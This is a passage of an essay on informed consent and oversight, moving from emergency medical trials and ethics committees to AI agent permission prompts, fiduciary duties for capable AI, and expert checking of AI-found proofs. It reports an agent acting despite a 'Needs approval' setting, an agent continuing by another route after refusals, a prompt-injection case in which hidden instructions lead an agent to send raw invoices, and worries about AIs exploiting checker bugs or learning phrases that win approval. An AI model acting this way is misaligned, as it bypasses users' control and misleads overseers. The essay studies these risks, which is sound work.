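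Emergency research can involve much greater risks. Suppose a hospital wants to test a drug for severe bleeding that must be given within an hour of injury. An unidentified man arrives unconscious after a car crash. He can't consent, his family can't be found in time, and the researchers couldn't have asked him beforehand because nobody knew he would crash. If the law always required consent, doctors could never properly test treatments for people like him and would go on using unproven ones.

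In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration created what FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) calls a "narrow exception" for such cases. The conditions are in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. A doctor who has no part in the study must agree with the committee's findings. The researchers must then do several things that ordinary trials do not require:

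- Before the trial, they consult representatives of the communities where it will take place, and publicly announce its plans, risks and expected benefits.
- During the hour in which the drug can work, they try to reach someone legally entitled to decide for the patient. If they can't, they try to find a relative and ask whether he or she objects.
- They set up an independent data monitoring committee to oversee the trial.
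- As soon as possible, they tell the patient or the family about the trial and explain that the patient can leave it.
- Afterwards, they publish the results and describe the people who took part.

Community consultation can reveal objections that the researchers had not foreseen, but it can't replace the man's consent, because his neighbours have no authority over his body. Some trials have also offered bracelets that people can wear to refuse in advance. The data monitoring committee protects patients more directly. An unconscious patient can't withdraw, so he relies on others to notice if the drug is doing harm. The committee's members can compare deaths in the two groups while the trial is running, which the treating doctors usually can't do because they don't know who is getting the drug. If more patients are dying on the drug, the committee can recommend stopping the trial.

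### Does review protect anyone?

Different committees often reach different decisions about the same study. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady of the NIH reviewed the research on American committees and found that they varied in how they applied the regulations, how long they took and what they decided. That year, Silberman and Kahn found in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* that committees given identical protocols (detailed study plans) sometimes asked for contradictory changes. Some disagreement is reasonable, since committees must judge whether a risk is worth taking, but some of the decisions Silberman and Kahn reviewed went against federal guidance.

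*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial committees. GAO staff invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery, then sent all three committees the same protocol. A board member at one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of another called it "junk". The third thought it "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously, without checking the false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device.

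The result shows that a company could shop around for approval, but not how often such mistakes happen, because the investigators had picked committees with relatively light paperwork. The investigators also set up a fake committee that advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a plan involving invasive surgery. HHS had registered the fake committee through an online form without checking that it existed. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that Coast, the committee that approved the device, closed within weeks, after an FDA warning letter.

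Fourteen years later, oversight was still limited. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 committees in the United States. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year, and the HHS office responsible for research protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that combined rate, inspecting every committee once would take about 17 years.

Inspectors check whether a committee follows the rules, but this may not show whether it protects research participants. Grady told CenterWatch, in *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, that none of the 45 studies she and Abbott found had tried to measure that protection. GAO reached a similar conclusion and recommended that HHS look for ways to measure it. The department consulted experts and held public meetings, but GAO recorded that it had not adopted any new measures by December 2025.

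It is hard to measure how many injuries committees prevent, because serious injuries in research are fairly rare and nearly all risky studies go through a committee, leaving few unreviewed ones for comparison. Much of the benefit may also come from deterrence, if researchers never propose studies they expect a committee to reject. One practical test would be to send many committees the same flawed protocol, as the undercover investigators did, and count how many notice the flaws. This would measure whether committees catch dangerous plans, but not how many injuries they prevent.

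Committees' discussions give some indirect evidence. Lidz and colleagues studied 104 reviews by 20 panels at large American medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 per cent of cases, but did not compare risks with benefits in half of cases. When studies posed more than minimal risk, 21 per cent of reviews did not cover ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these points beforehand and seen no problem. Still, the panels seem to have spent much of their effort on the consent document, where better wording has produced modest gains.

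Committees also see the consent form but not the conversation, even though the form's wording seems to matter less when staff are there to explain the study. A committee can approve an excellent form without learning that the doctor who hands it over says, "This is the best thing for you." The Common Rule lets committees observe the consent process or send someone else to observe it, and doing so more often would probably protect people better than another round of edits to the form.

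### An experiment on Reddit

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. In some, the model claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody who read or answered the researchers' comments had agreed to be in a study.

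An ethics committee at the university had considered the project beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules. Its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, said that the researchers had started personalising the arguments without going back to the committee. Under the Common Rule, a committee reviewing such a study could have stopped it, and the researchers would have needed approval for the change.

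The researchers argued that the subject was important and that warning people would have spoiled the test. A warning would have spoiled an experiment on the live forum, but that doesn't show that the research was impracticable without deception. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on posts copied from the same forum, without showing the replies to unsuspecting users. That method can't measure how people react in a real argument, but a committee could reasonably have asked the Zurich team to try it first.

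The university initially told the moderators that the risks had been minimal. Even if that was right, it did not answer their complaint that researchers had used people without asking. The Zurich team, like Mary Schloendorff's surgeons, could wrong people without injuring them. A committee that only weighs a study's risks against the knowledge it might produce will miss this kind of wrong. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review.

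### Cost and delay

Carl Schneider, who also criticizes mandated disclosure, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that committee review does more harm than good. He says research is seldom dangerous, while committees with vague standards and little accountability delay studies that could save lives.

Critics often cite a project led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins, in which intensive-care units in Michigan used a simple checklist to prevent catheter infections. Infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials objected that the project needed full committee review and patients' consent, although the university's own committee had considered it exempt. Data collection stopped for a time, and the officials later backed down.

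Review takes time and money, but Silberman and Kahn thought the evidence too limited to say how much. They made an exception for research at many sites, where separate reviews by each hospital's committee were clearly likely to be a burden. Most such US studies with federal funding must now use a single committee. Schneider could fairly reply that the benefits of review are just as poorly measured, and that those who impose a rule should have to show that it works. That is a good reason to test whether committees work, but abolishing them on the same evidence would also be risky.

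Some of the delay is avoidable without weakening the committee's veto. In a small sample that GAO examined, two commercial committees took about three weeks to reach final approval, while two attached to research institutions took about 18 weeks. Institutional committees often rely on unpaid members and meet less often. But commercial committees depend on fees from the companies whose studies they judge, much as credit rating agencies depend on fees from the companies they rate. By 2021 commercial committees were reviewing 48 per cent of research on investigational drugs, up from 25 per cent in 2012, and two firms backed by private equity did most of those reviews. Experts told GAO that such firms might approve studies quickly to please clients, though GAO did not measure whether they do.

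### May a committee overrule a dying patient?

Pearce's narrower objection, in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026), is that terminally ill patients should be able to set their own limit on risk. Someone with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis typically lives two to five years after diagnosis. A committee may decide that a new gene therapy is too uncertain to test on such patients, although its members don't have the disease and won't die if the trial starts late. Under Pearce's proposal, the committee would make sure that patients had clear and complete information, and independent monitors could still stop a trial that proved dangerous.

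Much of Pearce's evidence concerns drug regulators rather than ethics committees. For example, he cites an analysis of how readily a trial should declare a drug effective. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a useless drug, but the analysis found that 24 to 28 per cent would be better for pancreatic cancer, because patients lose so much by waiting for an effective drug. This finding concerns when to approve a drug after testing it, and has little bearing on whether a committee should check the test beforehand.

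Two critics replied, and Pearce answered them in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026). One of them, Min-Fu Tsan, said there was no evidence that committees delay trials. Pearce has good evidence that they do, since one project cut a committee's turnaround from 63 days to about 19. But another of his figures, a median of 784 days to open a site in a stroke trial, is counted from the first application to a regulatory authority, so we can't tell from it how much of that time was due to the committee.

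Tsan also accused Pearce of the therapeutic misconception, because he treats trials as a route to treatment. Pearce replied that he knows a trial may assign a patient to the control group, but that some chance of getting the drug is better than none. That is a coherent reason to join, but it does not show that most patients would think this way. Pearce expects clearer explanations to help them, though many people who read even the better consent forms still did not learn basic facts.

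The other critic, Robert Steel, worried about the effects on other people, including slower collection of reliable data if patients get drugs outside trials. Pearce answered that he wants to give them access inside trials. Somebody must then check that the trial can answer its question, and a patient's willingness to take risks doesn't show that it can. A dying woman who accepts a 30 per cent chance that a treatment will kill her could still be wronged if the study is too badly designed to produce useful results.

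Pearce's best argument is that the law already lets dying patients refuse treatment, enter a hospice and make other grave choices, so a terminal diagnosis can't disqualify them from accepting risk. But a trial, unlike a refusal of treatment, requires a researcher to offer something dangerous, often to hundreds of people, and the committee judges whether the researcher should make that offer. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer defended this kind of paternalism in 2007 as protection for a group. Researchers can't reliably tell which volunteers understand the risks, so a limit that protects those who don't will also restrict some who do.

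That defence justifies some limits, but not necessarily the ones that committees now set. Pearce cites the pandemic as proof that review can move faster, although *Human Research Protections during Emergencies*, a review of rapid ethics committees, found little research on how they perform. The Common Rule already allows greater risks where the possible benefit is greater, so a committee can approve a trial for dying patients that it would refuse for healthy people. The rule does not require the committee to include anyone with the disease. Adding such a member would be a smaller change than letting each patient set the limit, and would give the committee someone who knows what patients lose by waiting.

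## What do people understand when an AI agent asks for their approval?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through actions such as editing files, sending emails or buying things. Some of these actions do harm if they are wrong, so developers make the agent ask the user before taking them. Someone using an agent may answer dozens of these requests in an afternoon, whereas a trial participant answers one, after a committee has judged the study.

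In an example from the AI company Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, asks for approval to run a program's tests. The screen shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`), and a question asking whether to proceed, with four possible answers. The screen doesn't show why the agent chose the command or what could go wrong.

| Answer | What it authorises |
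|---|---|
| Yes | This command, once |
| Yes, and don't ask again | Any command beginning `npm test`, now and in later sessions on the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | This command, and then whatever a second AI model lets through |
| No | Nothing, though if the user adds a comment, the agent takes it as the reason and carries on working |

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network, but not before it reads files. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on its individual and team plans now normally begin in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that constant prompts had kept people from leaving long tasks to run unattended, and that some developers had turned the checks off altogether. It warns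 that the reviewing model may let risky actions through, for instance when the user's intention is ambiguous.

Other products require approval for different actions. OpenAI's help page describes an agent that asks users to confirm "high-impact actions" and requires them to watch while it works on certain websites. For agents that companies set up for their staff, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes human approval as the default for any action that can change data, but the agent's builder can change that default.

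Settings can also give users less control than they appear to. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. They asked why, and Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. A draft does little harm, and these products change quickly, but a user who had chosen that setting would reasonably expect to be asked.

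### How do people decide?

Most people who approve agents' actions at work are probably programmers, and they rely on a few rules of thumb. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Four considerations recurred:

- **Scope.** 81 per cent were more willing to agree when the request clearly limited what the agent could reach, such as a single folder.
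- **Risk.** Nearly everyone was more comfortable with requests only to read files, while 56 per cent would never give an agent administrator access to their computer.
- **Fit with the task.** 67 per cent were less likely to approve a request that did not match what they had asked for.
- **Reversibility.** One interviewee relied on backups and saved earlier versions of files to make mistakes recoverable, and preferred to do any justified deletion in person.

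These rules are useful because a user can apply most of them without understanding exactly how a command works. But they depend on the request accurately and completely describing what the action will affect.

Only 48 per cent of the programmers surveyed thought they read requests carefully, and 21 per cent approved by default. Repeated requests make this worse. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of prompts. In the survey, 73 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63 per cent had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. But nobody tested the programmers' understanding, and people who felt well informed by a trial's consent form had often missed the trial's main risk.

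In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans without a software background supervised an AI assistant in an online simulation of a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them. Every approval prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or sum of money involved.

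Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, including all seven unnecessary ones. The third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved some of the unnecessary actions when a prompt appeared.

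| Action nobody had requested | Approved every action | AI reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

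People who wrote their own rules were therefore the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually agreed when prompted. Part of the gap in the table is an artefact, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompt, leaving a more permissive group to answer it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 19 of all 35 people who wrote rules (54 per cent) ended up letting the assistant read private messages, compared with 35 per cent of those asked to approve every action.

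Yan could not establish why the people who wrote rules agreed so often. Thinking about the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment did not test this. Fatigue is not an obvious explanation, since they saw fewer prompts than the people who had to approve everything. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that wrote rules, though excluding these recruits gave a similar result.

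Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. A traveller may be glad that the assistant called the airport, and participants in a simulation had none of their own messages or money at risk. Still, even with plain descriptions, about a third of those who approved every action let the assistant read private messages it did not need. Participants in all three groups reported feeling firmly in control.

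### What exactly has the user agreed to?

Jerry Canterbury's surgeon proposed a laminectomy, an operation that surgeons had performed many times and that had a known risk of paralysis. Mary Schloendorff's surgeons had permission for an examination, so removing a tumour clearly went beyond it. The limits of an AI agent's permission are often much less clear, because the agent chooses many of its steps as it works.

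A single answer can cover many of those steps. Claude Code can write a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything. The user can then ask to review each edit, or approve the plan and switch to auto mode, where the second model reviews the later steps. A user who chooses auto mode has approved a description of the work written before the agent has run into any problems that might make it change course.

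*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who thought that one-off consent suits AI agents badly. In one example, an agent told to book a restaurant sends the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another. The user gets a table, but the first restaurant now has the address too. If the agent had asked about each restaurant separately, the user might have refused to share the address with the first one.

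Withdrawing consent is also harder for a user than for a trial participant, who can tell the researchers to stop. If the agent has passed part of the job to other agents, they may continue as if they still had permission, and companies that have received the data may keep it. The agent's work may also affect people who never agreed to it, such as those whose messages are in the user's inbox.

Even a refusal can be ambiguous. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about rejecting several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion, the refusal covers the blood however it is given, but clicking "No" may rule out only one command. Salerno and colleagues want to let users choose between forbidding an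 agent to open a password file and forbidding anything that requires the password.

If agents asked more often, each request would be easier to define, but Jenkins and colleagues expect people to treat frequent requests like cookie banners. They suggest, among other things, that agents ask only when they depart from the expected path. That would help with the second restaurant if someone had decided beforehand whether changing restaurants counted as a departure.

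### Showing what an action would bring about

The meaning of a step can also depend on what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

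Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. The two fullest displays included those instructions and a record of everything the agent had done. One listed the events in order. The other used the same facts to state the consequence directly above the buttons, namely that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent would send it to the auditor. The approver still had to decide whether that was allowed.

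| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Also the instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

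Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, people who saw the consequence approved forbidden requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people who saw the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from about 20 points less often to 4 points more often. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

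The test was also easier than ordinary use. Half of the requests were bad, so participants had reason to be suspicious, whereas a real user might see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. The consequence statements were also correct, and Hossain and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether people would notice a wrong one. They want such statements to be based on a separate record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own account.

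In both experiments, a careful person could work out the right answer from the instructions and the facts on the screen. Of the programmers, 74 per cent said they inspected the agent's changes themselves. These studies therefore concern everyday tasks that people can check, often with professional skill. They provide little evidence about proposals too complicated for any human to check, where the approver would have to trust the description.

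### When is it worth asking?

Hospitals face a related problem, because a patient's care may now involve many AI tools and nobody could consider a separate request about each. In September 2025, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a way to decide when hospitals should seek consent for a tool and when they should only notify the patient, in the medical journal *JAMA*. A hospital would ask how likely the tool is to cause physical harm, allowing for the chance that a clinician catches its errors, and whether the patient could do anything useful with the information. If the risk is high and the patient could use the information, the hospital should seek consent. If only one of these is true, it should notify the patient. If neither is true, it doesn't need to do either.

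A patient who is told that AI was used might opt out or be more careful. Mello, Char and Xu would tell patients when AI has drafted an email to them, because patients may then question something that looks odd. By the same reasoning, an agent should ask before deleting something permanently and say nothing about a routine test.

A 2026 commentary from Stanford Law School, *Consent All the Way Down*, makes three objections to the framework. It relies on clinicians to catch errors even though, by its own account, they often defer to the machine. It is based on the assumption that patients are too overloaded for broad disclosure, yet it relies on a daughter to check an AI-written nursing note about her mother. And it calls for hospitals to measure risks that many are not equipped to measure. In one 2025 survey, only 8 per cent of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify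 emerging AI risks.

The complaint about overload is the weakest. A patient who could not take in fifty notices at admission might still benefit from one line at the top of an email, just as diners can use a hygiene card in a restaurant window. It is fair to ask whether patients would then spot the errors, but the commentary gives no evidence that they wouldn't, and it acknowledges that hardly anyone has measured how well patients understand disclosures about AI.

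The worry about clinicians is serious, but it does not make the framework circular, because a hospital could insert known errors into a tool's output and count how many the staff catch. The main difficulty is that many hospitals may never run this test, and a hospital that hasn't measured the risk can easily call it low and tell patients nothing.

The commentary accepts that telling patients more also has drawbacks. Patients rated AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated them lower once they knew an AI had written them. Some patients might refuse a tool that would have served them better. The commentary reasonably replies that findings about messages and mammogram reading don't justify silence about every other tool.

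The framework helps least with a dangerous tool that patients can't avoid or check. It would require the hospital to notify them, but a notice would not make the tool safer. Their protection would depend on whether someone competent had tested it, and the commentary favors building institutions to do that testing over refining what patients are told.

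## Which lessons carry over to an AI more capable than the person it asks?

Someone supervising an AI much more capable than themselves may be unable to judge its requests, however carefully they read.

Suppose an AI system manages a town's pension fund, which holds $400 million for 2,000 current and former employees. The fund's board has seven unpaid members, including a librarian, a bus driver and a retired firefighter. The AI needs the board's approval for its proposal to sell the fund's ordinary shares and bonds and trade thousands of linked contracts instead, adjusting them every hour. It estimates that the fund would earn an average of 5.5 per cent a year instead of 4, or about $6 million more a year, with a 2 per cent chance each year of losing 30 per cent of the fund. No board member can tell whether these estimates are right, or whether a safer strategy would do as well.

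### Applying the safeguards to the pension fund

The AI could explain the strategy to each member and use teach-back to find and correct their mistakes. This would help, because the bus driver may hear "2 per cent" and think the danger negligible. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of at least one such loss in twenty years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. A member who can say "there's a one-in-three chance that we lose about $120 million before I retire" has understood a fact that matters to the decision. But if the true risk were 6 per cent a year, all seven members could repeat the AI's figures correctly and still be badly wrong, so somebody other than the AI would have to check those figures.

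The board could instead tell the AI to choose the strategy itself, which would at least be honest about who was making the judgement. To delegate properly, the members would need to know what they were handing over, receive reports they could follow, and be able to take back control. The right to take back control would not help much if the contracts tied up the money for ten years. The board also manages other people's money. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt explains that under common law an agent can normally pass work to a subagent only if the principal appears to have agreed, or in an emergency when nobody can reach the principal. By analogy, the town's employees should have some say before their board hands its judgement to the AI.

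An expert intermediary, such as an independent actuary, could receive the technical details in the board's place. She could compare the AI's figures with those of other funds and would know that the town's biggest employer is about to close. But unlike a doctor reading a drug warning, the actuary may be unable to understand what she receives if the strategy is built from thousands of contracts. She might approve it because the AI's last ten proposals had worked. To be a real safeguard, she would need tools for testing the strategy, no financial tie to the AI's developer, and the authority to reject it.

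Anyone bound by a best-interest duty would have to compare the strategy with simpler ones and ignore any fee the developer earned from the trades, regardless of what the board signed. The duty would need a person or company responsible for meeting it, evidence of why the AI chose this strategy, and some account of what is good for the fund's members.

Limits that no approval can lift would protect the members even if the board understood nothing. The law could require the fund to keep two years of pension payments in cash and never to borrow, and the bank holding the money could refuse any trade that broke these rules. Someone would have to choose the limits beforehand, and the limits would rule out some good strategies and still leave gaps. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI pursuing an incomplete goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an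 extreme. An AI barred from borrowing might find contracts that are not legally loans but can lose money just as fast.

A review committee could reject the strategy before the board saw it, as a research ethics committee can reject a trial. The committee could test the AI on invented funds with hidden dangers and count how many the AI noticed. It would need enough skill to design such tests and enough independence to fail a system the town had already paid for. It could not approve every hourly trade, so it would have to approve a range of behaviour and require the AI to get new approval before acting outside that range.

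Fixed limits and prior review carry over best to this case because they require the least of the board. Both still depend on finding people who can judge the AI, or at least test it.

### Duties of loyalty and care

Several legal scholars and computer scientists want AI systems to meet a fiduciary's two main duties: loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests first, and care, which means making informed and competent decisions. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, set out six steps for a company that owes these duties and uses AI to do the work. For the pension fund, the steps would raise these questions:

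- **Context.** What is the AI's job? It manages pension money and has no business shaping the town's politics.
- **Identification.** Who are the principals? They are presumably the 2,000 employees and pensioners, but local taxpayers may have to cover a shortfall.
- **Assessment.** What are the principals' interests, and how does anyone know?
- **Aggregation.** How should the AI weigh a pensioner of 80 against a teacher of 25?
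- **Loyalty.** Does the AI actually pursue those interests?
- **Care.** How much checking would a prudent fund manager do?

Benthall and Shekman argue that a principal's consent does not discharge the company's duty, and that the company must also design the system so that, as far as possible, people consent only to things in their interests. One of their reasons is especially important for a capable AI. A system trained to maximise some result, such as clicks on advertisements, can learn to present choices in ways that draw uninformed consent, even if nobody designed it to. If the pension AI's developers rewarded it whenever a board approved its proposals, it could learn which phrases make librarians and firefighters say yes.

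The law is unsettled, and Benthall and Shekman describe following the steps in their method as "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with it. Courts judge a fiduciary's conduct afterwards, so a company may be unable to guarantee compliance through design alone.

Kolt starts from the law of agency, which requires people acting on someone else's behalf to tell that person the important facts they know or should know. He points out that nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows", or whether it reports this accurately. That makes the duty hard to enforce if the pension AI has detected a danger and left it out of its summary.

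He also thinks that translating the duty of loyalty into something an AI can follow is, on some level, the AI alignment problem itself. A statute could require the pension AI to be loyal, but engineers would still have to work out how to make it loyal. One proposal he discusses is to presume that an AI is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. This would rightly put the burden on the AI, but a board that can't evaluate the strategy may not be able to evaluate the explanation either.

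In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientist Mark Riedl and law professor Deven Desai find a gap in the common practice of training AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They imagine a user who asks a shopping agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because its developer has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The pension AI could similarly choose a sound strategy that sends the trades through its developer's business partner.

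Riedl and Desai's longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), uses agency law to identify harms and then looks for engineering that avoids them. But they do not want courts to treat software as if it were a human agent. A human agent who spends $150 when told to spend no more than $100 may have to pay back the other $50. Software has no money of its own, but a payment system can refuse the transaction. That is better protection than a lawsuit when someone can write down the limit in advance, but it does not help the board decide whether a permitted trade is wise.

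### Where the comparison with professionals is weakest

A surgeon's colleagues can read the notes and judge whether the operation was reasonable, but the pension AI may have no human peer who could review its work. Kolt observes that even a human adviser's investment decision can be impossible for anyone to evaluate in advance, and an AI that trades faster than people can follow makes this worse. Other AI systems could review its work, but they may share its faults. If ten copies of one model all approve the strategy, the board has little more evidence than if one copy had approved it.

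However, people can test an AI in ways they can't test a surgeon. They can give it the same decision a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and record everything it does. If it recommends the risky strategy more often when its developer earns a fee, the pattern will be visible in the records. This partly makes up for the lack of peers, provided that the AI behaves the same way in tests as it does when real money is at stake.

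Nobody can usefully sue the AI. The town could sue the developer, but it would have to prove that negligence, not bad luck, caused the loss, and an event with a 2 per cent chance will sometimes happen to a careful manager. Penalties deter human agents because they want to keep their money and freedom. Kolt explains that an AI may not care about either, and that training it to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which stronger incentives would not fix. Liability is still worth having because it can make the developer test the system more carefully, but it affects the AI only indirectly.

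Professionals also share most of their clients' background values. A human fund manager knows without written instructions that an 80-year-old can't go back to work if her pension falls, and that the town would be horrified to find its pension fund evicting pensioners. An AI trained on human writing has plenty of information about such things, but it may not give them the weight that people would. Kolt warns that capable agents are likely to achieve goals that are easy to measure at the expense of those that are not. An AI managing the fund might therefore raise its return while neglecting a widow's worry about her heating bill, which is harder to measure.

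An AI could also make teach-back routine, which is a large advantage over a professional. A consultant who charged $300 an hour and spent three hours with each of the seven board members would cost $6,300, and would probably not come back a month later to see what they remembered. An AI could explain the strategy to each member separately, use examples from the library or the bus depot, answer the same question ten times without embarrassing anyone, and test them again the next month. It could do the same for all 2,000 people in the fund.

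The same patience could help the AI persuade the board, since an AI that can try many explanations can also find the one that gets approval. It would be safer to have a separate system explain the proposal, and for its developers to reward it when the board understands the proposal accurately, whether or not the board approves.

### Can experts check what laypeople can't follow?

In November 2026, experts quickly checked two sets of AI results that almost nobody else could have evaluated. One was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November, after finding it with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal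 proof as one exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day. Yet on 21 November the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

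1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid, according to several proof checkers written by different people.

Only the first of these needs human judgement about meaning, and it is easy to get wrong. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena Project, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the two-line version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone has to read the statement to catch this. In October 2026 OpenAI released about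 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed might have assumed so.

Checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. People began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but he still wrote a new checker, along with a proof that it can never accept a false proof. The Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

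Andrew Sutherland of MIT records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran many of the checks with Claude Code, so he used an Anthropic product to check a proof found with Anthropic's AI. This matters little, because anyone who doubts the result can run the checkers themselves. People can trust the theorem without trusting the AI, the company or Sutherland, even before mathematicians have explained the ideas behind the proof.

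The other results concerned lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist future quantum computers. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic shared several findings on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts. The most prominent was a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these codes.

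Two weeks later the panel published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) to explain to everyone else how serious the findings were. To break the current US standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. The attack matters because, if engineers scaled up these codes in a certain way, their protection against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon.

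The panel then gave advice that could not be derived from a proof. It told organisations to keep moving to the new codes, because quantum computers could break the old ones far more easily, and to use the highest security level they could support. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more kinds of code, "even at some cost in efficiency". Deciding how much efficiency to give up to guard against an attack that nobody has found requires a judgement about risk. Users can reasonably accept that judgement from cryptographers, because cryptographers have long experience of such choices and nearly all users want a code for the same purpose, to keep secrets. The panel also had to take some things on trust, such as Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers, which a checker cannot verify as it could a proof.

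The pension board's problem is more like the panel's advice than the Riemann proof. The AI could perhaps prove a statement of this kind:

P(the fund loses 30 per cent or more in a year, if markets follow model M) ≤ 0.02

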